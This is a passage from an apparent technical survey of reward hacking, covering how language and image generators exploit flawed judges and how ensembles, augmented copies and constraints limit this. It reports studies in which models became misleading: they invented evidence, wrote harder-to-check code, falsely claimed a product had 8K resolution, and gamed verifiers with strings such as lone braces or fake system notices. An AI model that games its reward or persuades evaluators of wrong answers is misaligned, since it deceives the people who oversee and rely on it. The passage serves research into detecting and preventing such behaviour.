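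The gold score does not always rise and then fall, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which it can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall first and then rise. A judge that adds the same constant to every score is badly calibrated but ranks all outputs correctly, so best-of-n against it never makes them worse. The outcome depends on whether the judge's errors favour the outputs that optimization makes more common.

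### Text that convinces without being right

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a synthetic gold score is limited because it treats the labels as the truth, although labelers sometimes choose what only appears to be right. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the reading task, they used a reward model trained either on general chatbot preferences or on human verdicts about this kind of argument. For programming, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because the evaluators mostly checked programs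 with a few simple tests of their own. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes and access to the passage, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which model had produced an output. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the evaluators' verdicts considerably.

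| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it measures how convincing the errors were. Carelessness does not explain the change, since the readers used their full three minutes in both cases and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. After training, the reading model invented more plausible evidence and no longer contradicted itself while defending a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to follow. One of its programs passed every test an evaluator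 wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but usually failed the evaluator's first test.

A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how ordinary this training was. It examined the code for the reading task and found that the policy received only about the first 480 tokens of passages that average 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage at all, so it could not recognize the right answer.

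Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern for the general reward model, in which the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell. They did not repeat the human evaluation, the task-specific setting or the programming runs, but they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, since real raters often can't check long documents.

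The critique seriously weakens the claim that standard training makes models misleading, but not the narrower finding that training made wrong answers more persuasive when the judge could not check them. That effect also carried over to people who had the passage. How much this matters in practice depends on how often judges have to grade work they cannot check.

Later studies in other settings also found that approval can rise while truthfulness falls, but none of them repeats the human test with full passages. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating after training on human-style feedback, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements all became more common in a simulated marketplace. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19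 models on 76,977 people. Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and prompting by up to 27%, and where these methods made models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. Because persuasion was the explicit aim, the study shows that people can reward inaccurate text but does not show that ordinary training leads to it.

The raters in the GLIDE study had an easier task than people judging arguments about a long passage. They needed only the image and a short caption, so they could reject CLIP's ranking at a glance. Someone judging an argument has to check it against the passage, and with only three minutes may rely on how the argument sounds. An image can pose the same difficulty, for example if the prompt asks for an accurate map of an unfamiliar city.

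Replacing the judge with a person helps only if the person can find out what is true. *RLHS* (2025) varied what the raters knew. In a simulated shop, training an assistant on immediate ratings raised customers' satisfaction but sharply reduced their actual benefit, and the assistant falsely claimed that a product had 8K resolution. When the assistant was trained on ratings given after a simulation of what followed the purchase, it admitted that the product lacked 8K resolution, and customers' benefit rose throughout training.

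## Which of a judge's errors the optimizer finds

Every judge described so far makes errors, but optimization turns only some of those errors into failures. Huang and colleagues' policy, for example, exploited their fine-tuned verifier but not the small reasoning model it came from, although both accepted many lone symbols in a fixed test. How training goes wrong therefore depends on how the optimizer searches for high scores as well as on what the judge wrongly accepts.

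### Following a slope or waiting for a sample

An optimizer that has the judge's gradient can follow it to any output, however improbable, so optimizing pixels directly can produce static that no image generator would draw. Putting a generator between the optimizer and the pixels limits which images the optimizer can reach. Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on prompts such as "bear" and "mouse", rewarding images that a classifier labelled "cat". The generator mostly kept the animals' shapes and gave them cat-like textures.

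A language policy that learns only from scores has no slope to follow. Suppose it produces some pattern f, such as a lone brace, with probability p_f, and the judge accepts the pattern with probability a_f. Let q be the judge's acceptance rate over all responses. If we treat each pattern as a single choice, which simplifies what a real network does, the average policy-gradient update to the pattern's logit (the number that sets its probability) is

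$$p_f\,(a_f - q)$$

If the policy never produces a pattern, the update for that pattern is zero, no matter how readily the judge would accept it. A pattern that the judge accepts less often than the average response becomes rarer.

### Predicting the first exploit

Lyu and colleagues tested whether these two rates, measured before training, can predict which flaw a policy will exploit first. They define a pattern's exposure as the number of rewarded responses it should earn per training step:

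$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}$$

N is the number of responses per step, p̂ is the share of the policy's responses that show the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for it. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that the policy produces 4% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time yields about 6.1 rewards per step. A pattern that the policy produces 0.3% of the time yields about 0.7, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time.

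Lyu and colleagues tested seven judges on 471 mathematics problems, giving each judge one fixed string for each of 14 patterns. Thirteen patterns came from Huang and colleagues' worthless answers and included "{", gibberish, a fake system notice and bare assertions that the answer is correct. The other was the opener "Thought process:". On 90% of the problems, one judge, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, accepted an assertion that the answer was correct and provable, even though it had the reference answer.

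The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never produced any of the 14 patterns by itself (19 of 174,760 responses). The team therefore planted them by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with the strings. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the team rotated these doses across three versions of the policy. They then sampled each version to measure p̂ and recorded their predictions.

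The 36 main runs used GRPO for 300 steps, with eight answers to each of 32 problems per step and the judge as the only reward. Of these, 24 runs tested four judges, with 12 runs on hard problems and 12 on easy ones. Another nine tested three further judges on hard problems, and three control runs used a policy without planted patterns. The team counted a pattern as exploited when wrong but accepted answers of that kind rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

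Policies exploited a pattern in 12 runs.

| Predictor | First exploited pattern ranked highest | AUROC, 24 core runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Rate of production alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | Cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

The AUROC is the probability that a predictor scores an exploited pattern higher than an unexploited one, with both drawn at random from the core runs. The false-positive rate does well on this measure, probably because there are many patterns that the judges hardly ever accept, and any sensible predictor rules those out. The false-positive rate is much worse at picking the winner among the remaining patterns. In five of the 12 runs, the winner had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest production rate.

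Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. For an exposure of x, the first exploited pattern crossed the threshold at roughly step

$$t \approx \frac{280}{x^{1.03}}$$

The pattern with 6.1 rewards per step would take off at about step 43. The one with 0.7 would need about 410 steps, which is longer than a whole run, though that estimate extrapolates beyond the data. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in the main runs.

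These results help explain the puzzle in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both of their judges, the small reasoning model and its fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, and the original accepted it on 13%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs. They exploited the original in only one run, which was also the only run where a pattern's exposure against it exceeded 1.92.

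### When the two rates disagree

In six more runs, the team planted just two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted one pattern would win and one of exposure's two factors predicted the other would. The table gives one run for each pair, with the winner first.

| Judge | Pattern | Produced | Accepted | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
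| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 |
| | Claim that the answer is provable | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that the answer is provable | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 |
| | Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 |

The pattern with the higher exposure won in all six runs. Exploitation began between steps 40 and 60, somewhat earlier than the formula predicted.

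The first pattern to spread did not always last. In the run with "{" and "Thought process:", the brace began to spread at step 40, but "Thought process:" followed at step 50 and had replaced it by step 300. The update formula suggests why. At the start, the judge accepted about a fifth of all responses, so both patterns beat the average. Once most responses were braces, the average was close to the brace's 69%, and only a pattern that the judge accepted more often could still gain. Exposure therefore predicts which flaw the policy exploits first, but the policy may later move to the flaw that the judge accepts most often.

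Blocking a single pattern did little to prevent exploitation. In four repeated runs, a rule rejected one pattern outright, and the policy still exploited another. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate did so in none. In the two runs where the rule blocked the previously exploited pattern, exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

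### Why exploits took hold only on hard problems

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 were not exploited. The judges were equally lenient on both sets, accepting 14.7% of the planted patterns in each. The difference comes from how GRPO compares answers within a group.

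If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

This is the GRPO formula for rewards of 0 and 1, with the sample version of the standard deviation, which makes the values slightly smaller than with the ordinary version. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and 65% of answers to easy ones. For an exploit that the judge accepts 60% of the time, these rates give the following advantages:

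| | Hard problems (q = 0.20) | Easy problems (q = 0.65) |
|---|---|---|
| When the judge accepts the exploit | +1.87 | +0.69 |
| When the judge rejects it | −0.47 | −1.27 |
| Average | +0.94 | −0.10 |

On hard problems, the policy's honest attempts mostly fail, so the exploit scores higher and training makes it more common. On easy problems, the exploit scores slightly lower than an honest attempt, so training discourages it. Lyu and colleagues therefore built a second predictor that uses the average advantage instead of the false-positive rate. This raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.993, mainly by ranking the harmless patterns on easy problems lower.

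Some versions of GRPO skip the division by the standard deviation, but this would not remove the effect, because an accepted answer would still get about twice the advantage on hard problems. Difficulty may not explain the whole difference, since the hard and easy sets also came from different mixtures of sources and the team did not train on sets from a single source. If it does, developers face a trade-off. GRPO gets no signal from problems that a policy always solves, which is a reason to train on hard ones, but a judge's errors have the most influence on hard problems.

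### Planted patterns and stronger policies

The main limitation is that the team planted the exploits, replacing about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples with the strings in the main runs. Without planting, the 14 patterns together would have earned fewer than 0.03 rewards per step even from a judge that accepted all of them, and the three control runs showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters and answered only mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The experiment shows which of several available exploits comes to dominate, but not how often exploits become available in ordinary training. They sometimes do, since Huang and colleagues' policy discovered "{" without any planting.

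Newer judges accept fewer of these strings. The newest one in the training runs, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems, "Thought process:" on only 3.2%, and the other strings almost never. One such string can be enough for exploitation, because a policy that wrote "{" 4% of the time would earn 8.7 rewards per step. But when the brace made up 0.3% of the fine-tuning data, the team predicted no exploitation and found none. They also audited a later model, Qwen3.8-27B, which accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems, "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other strings. They did not train against it because either string could have earned less than 0.17 rewards per step.

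Such a judge may still be unsafe with a stronger policy, because the audit covers only known strings. A capable policy rarely writes a lone brace, but on problems beyond its ability it often writes a plausible wrong solution. Suppose it does so 80% of the time and the judge accepts 3% of these solutions. That gives 6.1 wrongly rewarded responses per step, as many as the crude exploit in the first example. Training would favour whatever distinguishes the 3% that pass, such as a confident tone or a step that is hard to check, rather than wrong solutions in general, since the judge rejects nearly all of them. No one has measured exposure for errors of this kind, and they are harder to count than braces. They resemble the persuasive wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' experiments more than anything on the list of 14.

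### Do gradients make image generators exploit more?

If access to the judge's gradient lets an optimizer find more of the judge's errors, image generators trained with their scorers' gradients should exploit those scorers more than generators trained on scores alone. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024) proposed this after comparing five ways to train Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward, a model of human preferences. Two of them, DRaFT and the similar ReFL, backpropagate from the score. People then compared images for 400 prompts, with five raters for each comparison.

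| Method | Uses the judge's gradient | ImageReward score | Rank with human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | Yes | 1.290 | 4 |
| Policy gradient | No | 0.845 | 1 |
| DRaFT | Yes | 0.818 | 3 |
| Reward-weighted training | No | 0.438 | 2 |
| RAFT (training on top-scoring samples) | No | 0.338 | 5 |

ReFL had by far the highest score, but people ranked it second to last. Both ReFL and DRaFT, the two gradient methods, often produced over-detailed images with fine-grained noise. ReFL's low rank could simply reflect more optimization. DRaFT is the better comparison because it scored almost the same as the policy-gradient method, and people still liked its images less. But that preference could be due to the ordinary training on real images that the team added to the policy-gradient runs to prevent over-optimization, or to the much smaller batches DRaFT had to use because of its memory needs.

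Differences in speed also complicate such comparisons. Clark and colleagues found that DRaFT, which uses the scorer's gradient, maximized an aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than the policy-gradient method DDPO. After equal training time, DRaFT has therefore optimized the score much further, and it may look more prone to exploitation for that reason alone.

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS using gradients, and measured how far the score dropped when each image was changed slightly in the direction that lowered it most. The larger this drop, the lower the images scored on two preference models not used in training, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. This would be expected if the gradient leads to narrow peaks where the judge is wrong. The evidence is weaker than the correlations suggest, because the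 drop and the other models' scores may both simply change as training goes on, and there was no comparison run that used scores without gradients.

Generators trained only on a judge's scores, without its gradient, also produce strange textures. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, the main versions of GRPO used for images, train this way. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) shows horizontal and vertical stripes in DanceGRPO's images. *Step Back to Move Forward* (2026) reports that the same method, trained on the preference model PickScore, drifted towards fine textures, blurred edges and ambiguous shapes. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that image quality collapsed around step 160 of training on HPS, while the HPS score kept rising.

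The most direct test is in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026). The method generates two slightly different images from the same starting noise, scores both, and trains the generator towards the better one in proportion to the difference in score. This estimates the judge's gradient from scores alone. The team then replaced the estimate with the true gradient and left the rest of the method unchanged. Access to the gradient made almost no difference to the best result on a separate benchmark of how well images match their prompts: 83.73 with the gradient and 84.25 without it.

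How a method uses the gradient mattered much more. When the team also backpropagated through the sampling steps, which is closer to what DRaFT does, the best result fell to 68.78. Some of the problems that people blame on gradient access may therefore come from unstable training. However, the benchmark measures prompt matching and would not detect many adversarial textures.

Score-only training can produce artifacts of its own. Flow-GRPO's images developed grid patterns after about 500 rounds of training. The patterns were severe at round 830 and gone by round 835, which would be odd if the judge rewarded them. McAllister and colleagues think that the judge mildly penalized the patterns and that they arose from random drift, because most of each Flow-GRPO update is noise unrelated to the score.

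A short calculation shows why withholding the gradient protects an image scorer so little. Diffusion models can add random noise at each sampling step, so a policy-gradient method sees many small variations of an image. If ε is that noise and σ its strength, the score is approximately r(x) + σ∇r(x)·ε. Multiplying by ε and averaging gives

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x + \sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\,\big] \approx \nabla r(x)$$

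An optimizer can thus estimate the slope from the scores of enough noisy copies. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Score Matching* that many gradient-based and score-only methods for diffusion models estimate the same ideal correction to the generator. The gradient-based estimates vary less, but they are biased when the image is still mostly noise. The score-only estimates are unbiased but become less precise as the image gets clearer.

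Text is discrete and has no such small variations, so scoring a policy's samples gives little information about strings it has never written. How often a policy produces an exploit therefore limits the optimizer much more in language than in images, at least until training or fine-tuning data makes the exploit common.

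## Averaging over altered copies and over several judges

Blocking exploits one at a time achieves little when an optimizer has others to choose from. The first remedy image makers adopted was to make many randomly altered copies of each candidate image, score them all and optimize the average score, which requires no list of exploits.

### Scoring many copies of one image

Liu and colleagues call their version AugCLIP. For a text T and an image I, it is

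$$s_{\text{AugCLIP}}(T, I) = \mathbb{E}_{I' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid I)}\big[\, s_{\text{CLIP}}(T, I')\,\big]$$

where π is the distribution of altered copies I′. The alterations randomly change the image's colours, position and size, and blank out part of it.

An adversarial texture works only if its pixels line up with what CLIP's encoder responds to, and a small shift or change of size can break that alignment. Suppose a texture adds 0.20 to a dog picture's score for "cat" but works in only 5% of the altered copies, while a real cat adds 0.10 and stays recognizable in 90% of them. The texture raises the unaltered picture's score twice as much as the cat does, but averaged over the copies, it adds 0.01 and the cat adds 0.09. The gradient of the average is the average of the copies' gradients, so directions that help only a few copies largely cancel.

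This is why averaging made FuseDream's search turn the dog into a cat. Liu and colleagues report that AugCLIP also withstood the one-step attack that had raised a photograph's plain CLIP score.

They also generated images for 30,000 captions and had two models pick each image's caption out of 100 candidates. One model was CLIP, and the other was a retrieval model that the search had not used.

| Images | CLIP picks the right caption | Other model picks it |
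|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 82.8% | 68.6% |
| BigSleep, an earlier CLIP search with the same generator | 91.9% | 28.8% |
| FuseDream | 98.5% | 66.1% |

CLIP scored images from both searches as better matches to their captions than real photographs, so its scores for images optimized against it were probably inflated. The other model scored FuseDream's images close to real photographs and BigSleep's far below them. Averaging may not explain the whole difference, because FuseDream also started each search from the best of 10,000 random latents.

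Crowson and colleagues averaged over copies for a different reason. They found the gradient from a single image too noisy to follow. VQGAN-CLIP takes random crops of the image, flips, tilts or stretches them, changes their perspective and colours, and adds noise. In the team's sample pictures, tilting and stretching reduced clutter and repeated objects, changes of perspective made the geometry more consistent, and noise separated the foreground from the background.

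### What survives a crop

The method takes little computation because simple image operations can produce the copies, and a cropped, tilted or slightly noisy picture of a cathedral still shows a cathedral. Most of the computation goes into running CLIP on each copy. CLIP can also give the copies reasonable scores, since its training images showed things in many colours, positions and views.

Altering an image can change its meaning. A flip swaps left and right, and a crop can reduce six turtles to four. Crowson and colleagues recognized that a crop might remove an important object, but this caused no trouble in practice.

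A bigger limitation is that averaging removes only the exploits that the alterations disrupt. The word "iPod" stays legible in most copies, and an oversaturated picture stays oversaturated, so averaging should do little against typographic exploits or exaggerated traits. Some adversarial textures also survive alteration, as most ordinary adversarial images did when Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped and recoloured them.

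### Altered copies of a text

Text has no operation as safe as a crop. Deleting one word can remove a "not", and changing one digit can make a correct solution wrong.

For judges that compare two answers, swapping the order of the answers is the closest equivalent to altering an image, since it leaves their meaning unchanged. If the judge prefers one answer by d but adds a bonus b to whichever comes first, the two orders give d + b and d − b, which average to d. This removes only position bias, and it doesn't apply to judges that grade one answer at a time.

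Asking the judge the same question several times averages out the randomness in its replies but doesn't remove an error it makes every time. A majority vote can make a likely error more likely. If a judge accepts a worthless answer 60% of the time, a majority vote over five independent verdicts accepts it 68% of the time.

Paraphrasing resembles cropping more closely, but it needs a language model to write each copy, and that model may change the meaning or correct a mistake. Paraphrasing also won't expose every exploit. For example, a paraphrase of "Let's solve this problem step by step" is another empty opener, and judges accepted several of those.

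### Reward models under rewording

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested how much rewording and other superficial changes affect a judge's verdict. It gave ten leading reward models pairs of responses from the RewardBench benchmark, altered in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. The alterations included paraphrasing, adding typing errors, wrapping the text in quotation marks, and adding meaningless comments to computer code. Reward models of every size and type became less accurate, in many cases falling below the 50% expected from guessing.

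The mathematics questions show one cause. In RewardBench, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box, and the wrong one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so that model had relied partly on the format. The alterations also affected rankings among the seven reward models that output a score directly. The model that was most accurate on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 alterations.

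Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give a response y and its paraphrase ỹ similar scores. With h as the human rating, the loss for each example is

$$\big(r(x, y) - h\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x, y) - r(x, \tilde y)\big)^2$$

and they set α to 10. For comparison, they trained another model with the paraphrases as ordinary extra examples. The table gives accuracy on the original pairs, followed by accuracy on the altered ones.

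| Part of the benchmark | Standard training | Paraphrases as extra data | Trained for consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

Training for consistency roughly halved the drop in accuracy caused by the alterations on both chat sets, but on the harder set about half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. On safety, the model trained this way was less accurate than the standard one both before and after the alterations. On the other sets, it gained 3 to 4 points on altered text. The training also helped against alterations it had not included. On reasoning, the drop from alterations other than paraphrasing shrank from 21.9 to 16.6 points,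 although the drop from paraphrasing grew slightly.

The team also used the reward models to pick the best of 64 responses. An LLM judge preferred the consistent model's choices to the standard model's in up to 59% of comparisons. The judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, had also written the training paraphrases, so it may have favoured the consistent model. Choosing among 64 samples is also mild optimization, at about 3.2 nats of KL divergence, so the result is little evidence about long reinforcement learning runs. Tamber and colleagues got only weak results from paraphrase training.

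Averaging over altered inputs has helped less with text than with images. Rewording exposes fragile judgments, as cropping does, but reworded copies take more resources to produce and are less reliable, and the measured gains are small.

### How much several judges can average away

A developer can also leave the output alone and average the scores of several judges. Suppose each judge's error has a mean of zero and a variance of s², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r, so that their covariance is rs². The variance of the sum of n errors consists of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

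$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{n s^2 + n(n-1)\,r s^2}{n^2} = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

If r is 0.5, three judges reduce the variance to 0.67s², which makes the typical error 18% smaller. An unlimited number of judges would reduce the variance to 0.5s², the same as two judges with independent errors. The shared part of the error, rs², remains because averaging only reduces the part that differs between judges.

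An optimizer looks for outputs that the judges overrate, so the effect under selection matters more than the typical error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analysed choosing the highest-scoring of m candidates. If v is the variance of the average error and large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, the expected overrating of the winner is at most

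$$\sqrt{2\,v \log m}$$

apart from a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect the choice. With r at 0.5, three judges have the same bound for 1,000 candidates as a single judge has for 100. Unlimited judges reach it at 10,000 candidates. More judges therefore allow a longer search, but the bound keeps growing with the search as long as they share any error.

### Combined rewards for images

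In image generation, people often combine judges that measure partly different things. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) improved pictures from one-step diffusion models. For each picture, it adjusted the starting noise over 50 gradient steps to raise a weighted sum of the CLIP score and scores from three models of human preference (HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward). The table shows how well the pictures matched the colours, shapes and textures in the prompts, along with a separate aesthetic score.

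| Score optimized | Colour | Shape | Texture | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.551 | 0.445 | 0.569 | 5.647 |
| CLIP | 0.663 | 0.550 | 0.662 | 5.475 |
| HPSv2 | 0.644 | 0.545 | 0.686 | 5.752 |
| PickScore | 0.634 | 0.507 | 0.624 | 5.711 |
| ImageReward | 0.772 | 0.610 | 0.733 | 5.611 |
| All four | 0.783 | 0.624 | 0.747 | 5.704 |

CLIP and ImageReward each improved the match with the prompt but lowered the aesthetic score. The combination gave the best match and also raised the aesthetic score. ImageReward alone matched the prompt almost as well, but this may be misleading because ImageReward and the model that measured the match are both built on BLIP, an image-text model.

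A second comparison, on a smaller set of prompts, shows the benefit of combining scores more clearly. Optimizing the CLIP score alone raised it from 0.362 to 0.483 and raised colour accuracy by 9.7 percentage points. Optimizing all four scores together raised the CLIP score only to 0.437, but it raised colour accuracy, for which the CLIP score was a proxy, by 21.7 points.

People preferred ReNO's images to those of the unmodified generator in up to 77% of comparisons, but they did not compare images optimized for a single reward with images optimized for the combination. ReNO also limits the number of optimization steps and keeps the noise close to its usual distribution, so the ensemble was not its only protection against reward hacking.

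Using several judges has helped less in other cases. Fort and Whitaker found only a small gain from using several CLIP models in Direct Ascent Synthesis, and combining HPS with an object detector still left Janus-Pro's images oversaturated. Shared origins may limit the benefit. HPSv2 and PickScore, for example, both build on the same type of CLIP model.

### Reward models from different seeds

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much language reward models need to differ from one another. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which determined their starting weights and the sample of training text they saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times, with different seeds, on each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts,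 helpful dialogue, and summarizing news without factual errors. This produced 25 reward models per size for each task.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. On the Reddit task, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when used to pick the best of 16 responses, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time on both the Reddit and dialogue tasks. Reward models that shared pretraining with the one making the choice also rated the chosen responses higher than models with different pretraining did, apparently because they shared some errors from pretraining.

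The team built ensembles of five models. Bradley–Terry training leaves the zero point of the scores arbitrary for every prompt, which would make a median or minimum across models meaningless. The team therefore added a small penalty that keeps scores centred near zero. The choice between mean, median and more cautious combinations made little difference.

In best-of-n selection on the Reddit task, summaries chosen by a single large reward model beat those of the starting policy 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and one with different pretraining seeds to 90%. In reinforcement learning, the gold score sometimes fell while the optimized reward rose. This happened most often with single reward models, and with pretraining ensembles only at the smallest size.

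The gold score came from a larger T5 model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared errors with the judges. As a second check, Eisenstein and colleagues had Google's PaLM 2 compare responses in both orders, eight times per order, and took a majority vote. The ensembles also did better than single reward models in these comparisons, but the comparisons showed more reward hacking than the T5 scores had. On dialogue, they showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble in best-of-n selection.

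Even the pretraining ensembles did not prevent failures that all their members encouraged:

- In dialogue, about half of the trained policy's answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% of the answers in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post.
- News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary has less in it that could be wrong.

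The preference data contained few answers this extreme. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction on answers far from their training data. Training with different seeds can't correct this if the models learn the same preference for lists or length from the same labels.

### More judges, same mistakes

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical result on this limit for reward models drawn independently from the same training process. As the number of reward models n grows, the gold score of a policy optimized against their average approaches that of a policy optimized against the process's average judge. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many reward models.

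If the reward models are right on average, the policy approaches the best one possible for the chosen KL penalty, but if they share a bias, it approaches the policy that is best for the biased score. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the KL penalty shrinks, because the constant in the team's bound can grow exponentially.

Judges from different companies can still make correlated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 examples, each labelled by 100 people. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise that number above about 2.6.

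The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% on the first dataset. Different prompts, temperatures and written reasoning made little difference. The judges shared these errors even though no policy was being optimized against them.

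Training experiments gave similar results. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on rewards from several evaluating models instead of one. The reward curve became smoother, but late in training the reward still rose while accuracy on school mathematics fell. WARM averages the weights of several reward models instead of their scores. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), the win rate of policies trained with WARM began to fall during the second pass through the data.

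The benefits of ensembles have partly carried over from images to language. Ensembles made optimization more reliable in both, and in language they usually delayed over-optimization. Errors shared by all the judges remained.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Afrin and Shihab prove that a developer cannot detect these errors from the judges' scores alone, even by checking how much the judges disagree. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores are exactly what they would be if the answer were that much better. Judges whose errors are independent can also disagree widely and still have an accurate average.

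In Kohli's main test, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 examples and right on 90.9% of them. Nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Detecting a shared error requires a measure from outside the panel, which has errors of its own. Afrin and Shihab recommend two such measures that work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a held-out judge, because two closely related language models may share the panel's mistake.

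## Keeping outputs close to what the generator already produces

Averaging can't remove an error that all the judges share, but the error does harm only if the optimizer reaches outputs where it occurs. A judge is usually most reliable on outputs like those in its training data, so a developer can confine the search to such outputs instead of repairing the judge. Most methods do this with a generator. They let the optimizer raise the score but penalize it for moving away from what the generator already produces.

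### Searching a generator's latent space

Searching a generator's latent space is a loose restriction of this kind. BigGAN at least kept FuseDream's search to natural-looking images, but VQGAN restricts a search less. Crowson and colleagues found that an unconstrained search through its latents produced unstructured images. Averaging over altered copies helped, but patches of unwanted texture often remained. They therefore added a penalty on the latent's values Z_i to the CLIP loss:

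$$\text{Loss} = L_{\text{CLIP}} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_i Z_i^2$$

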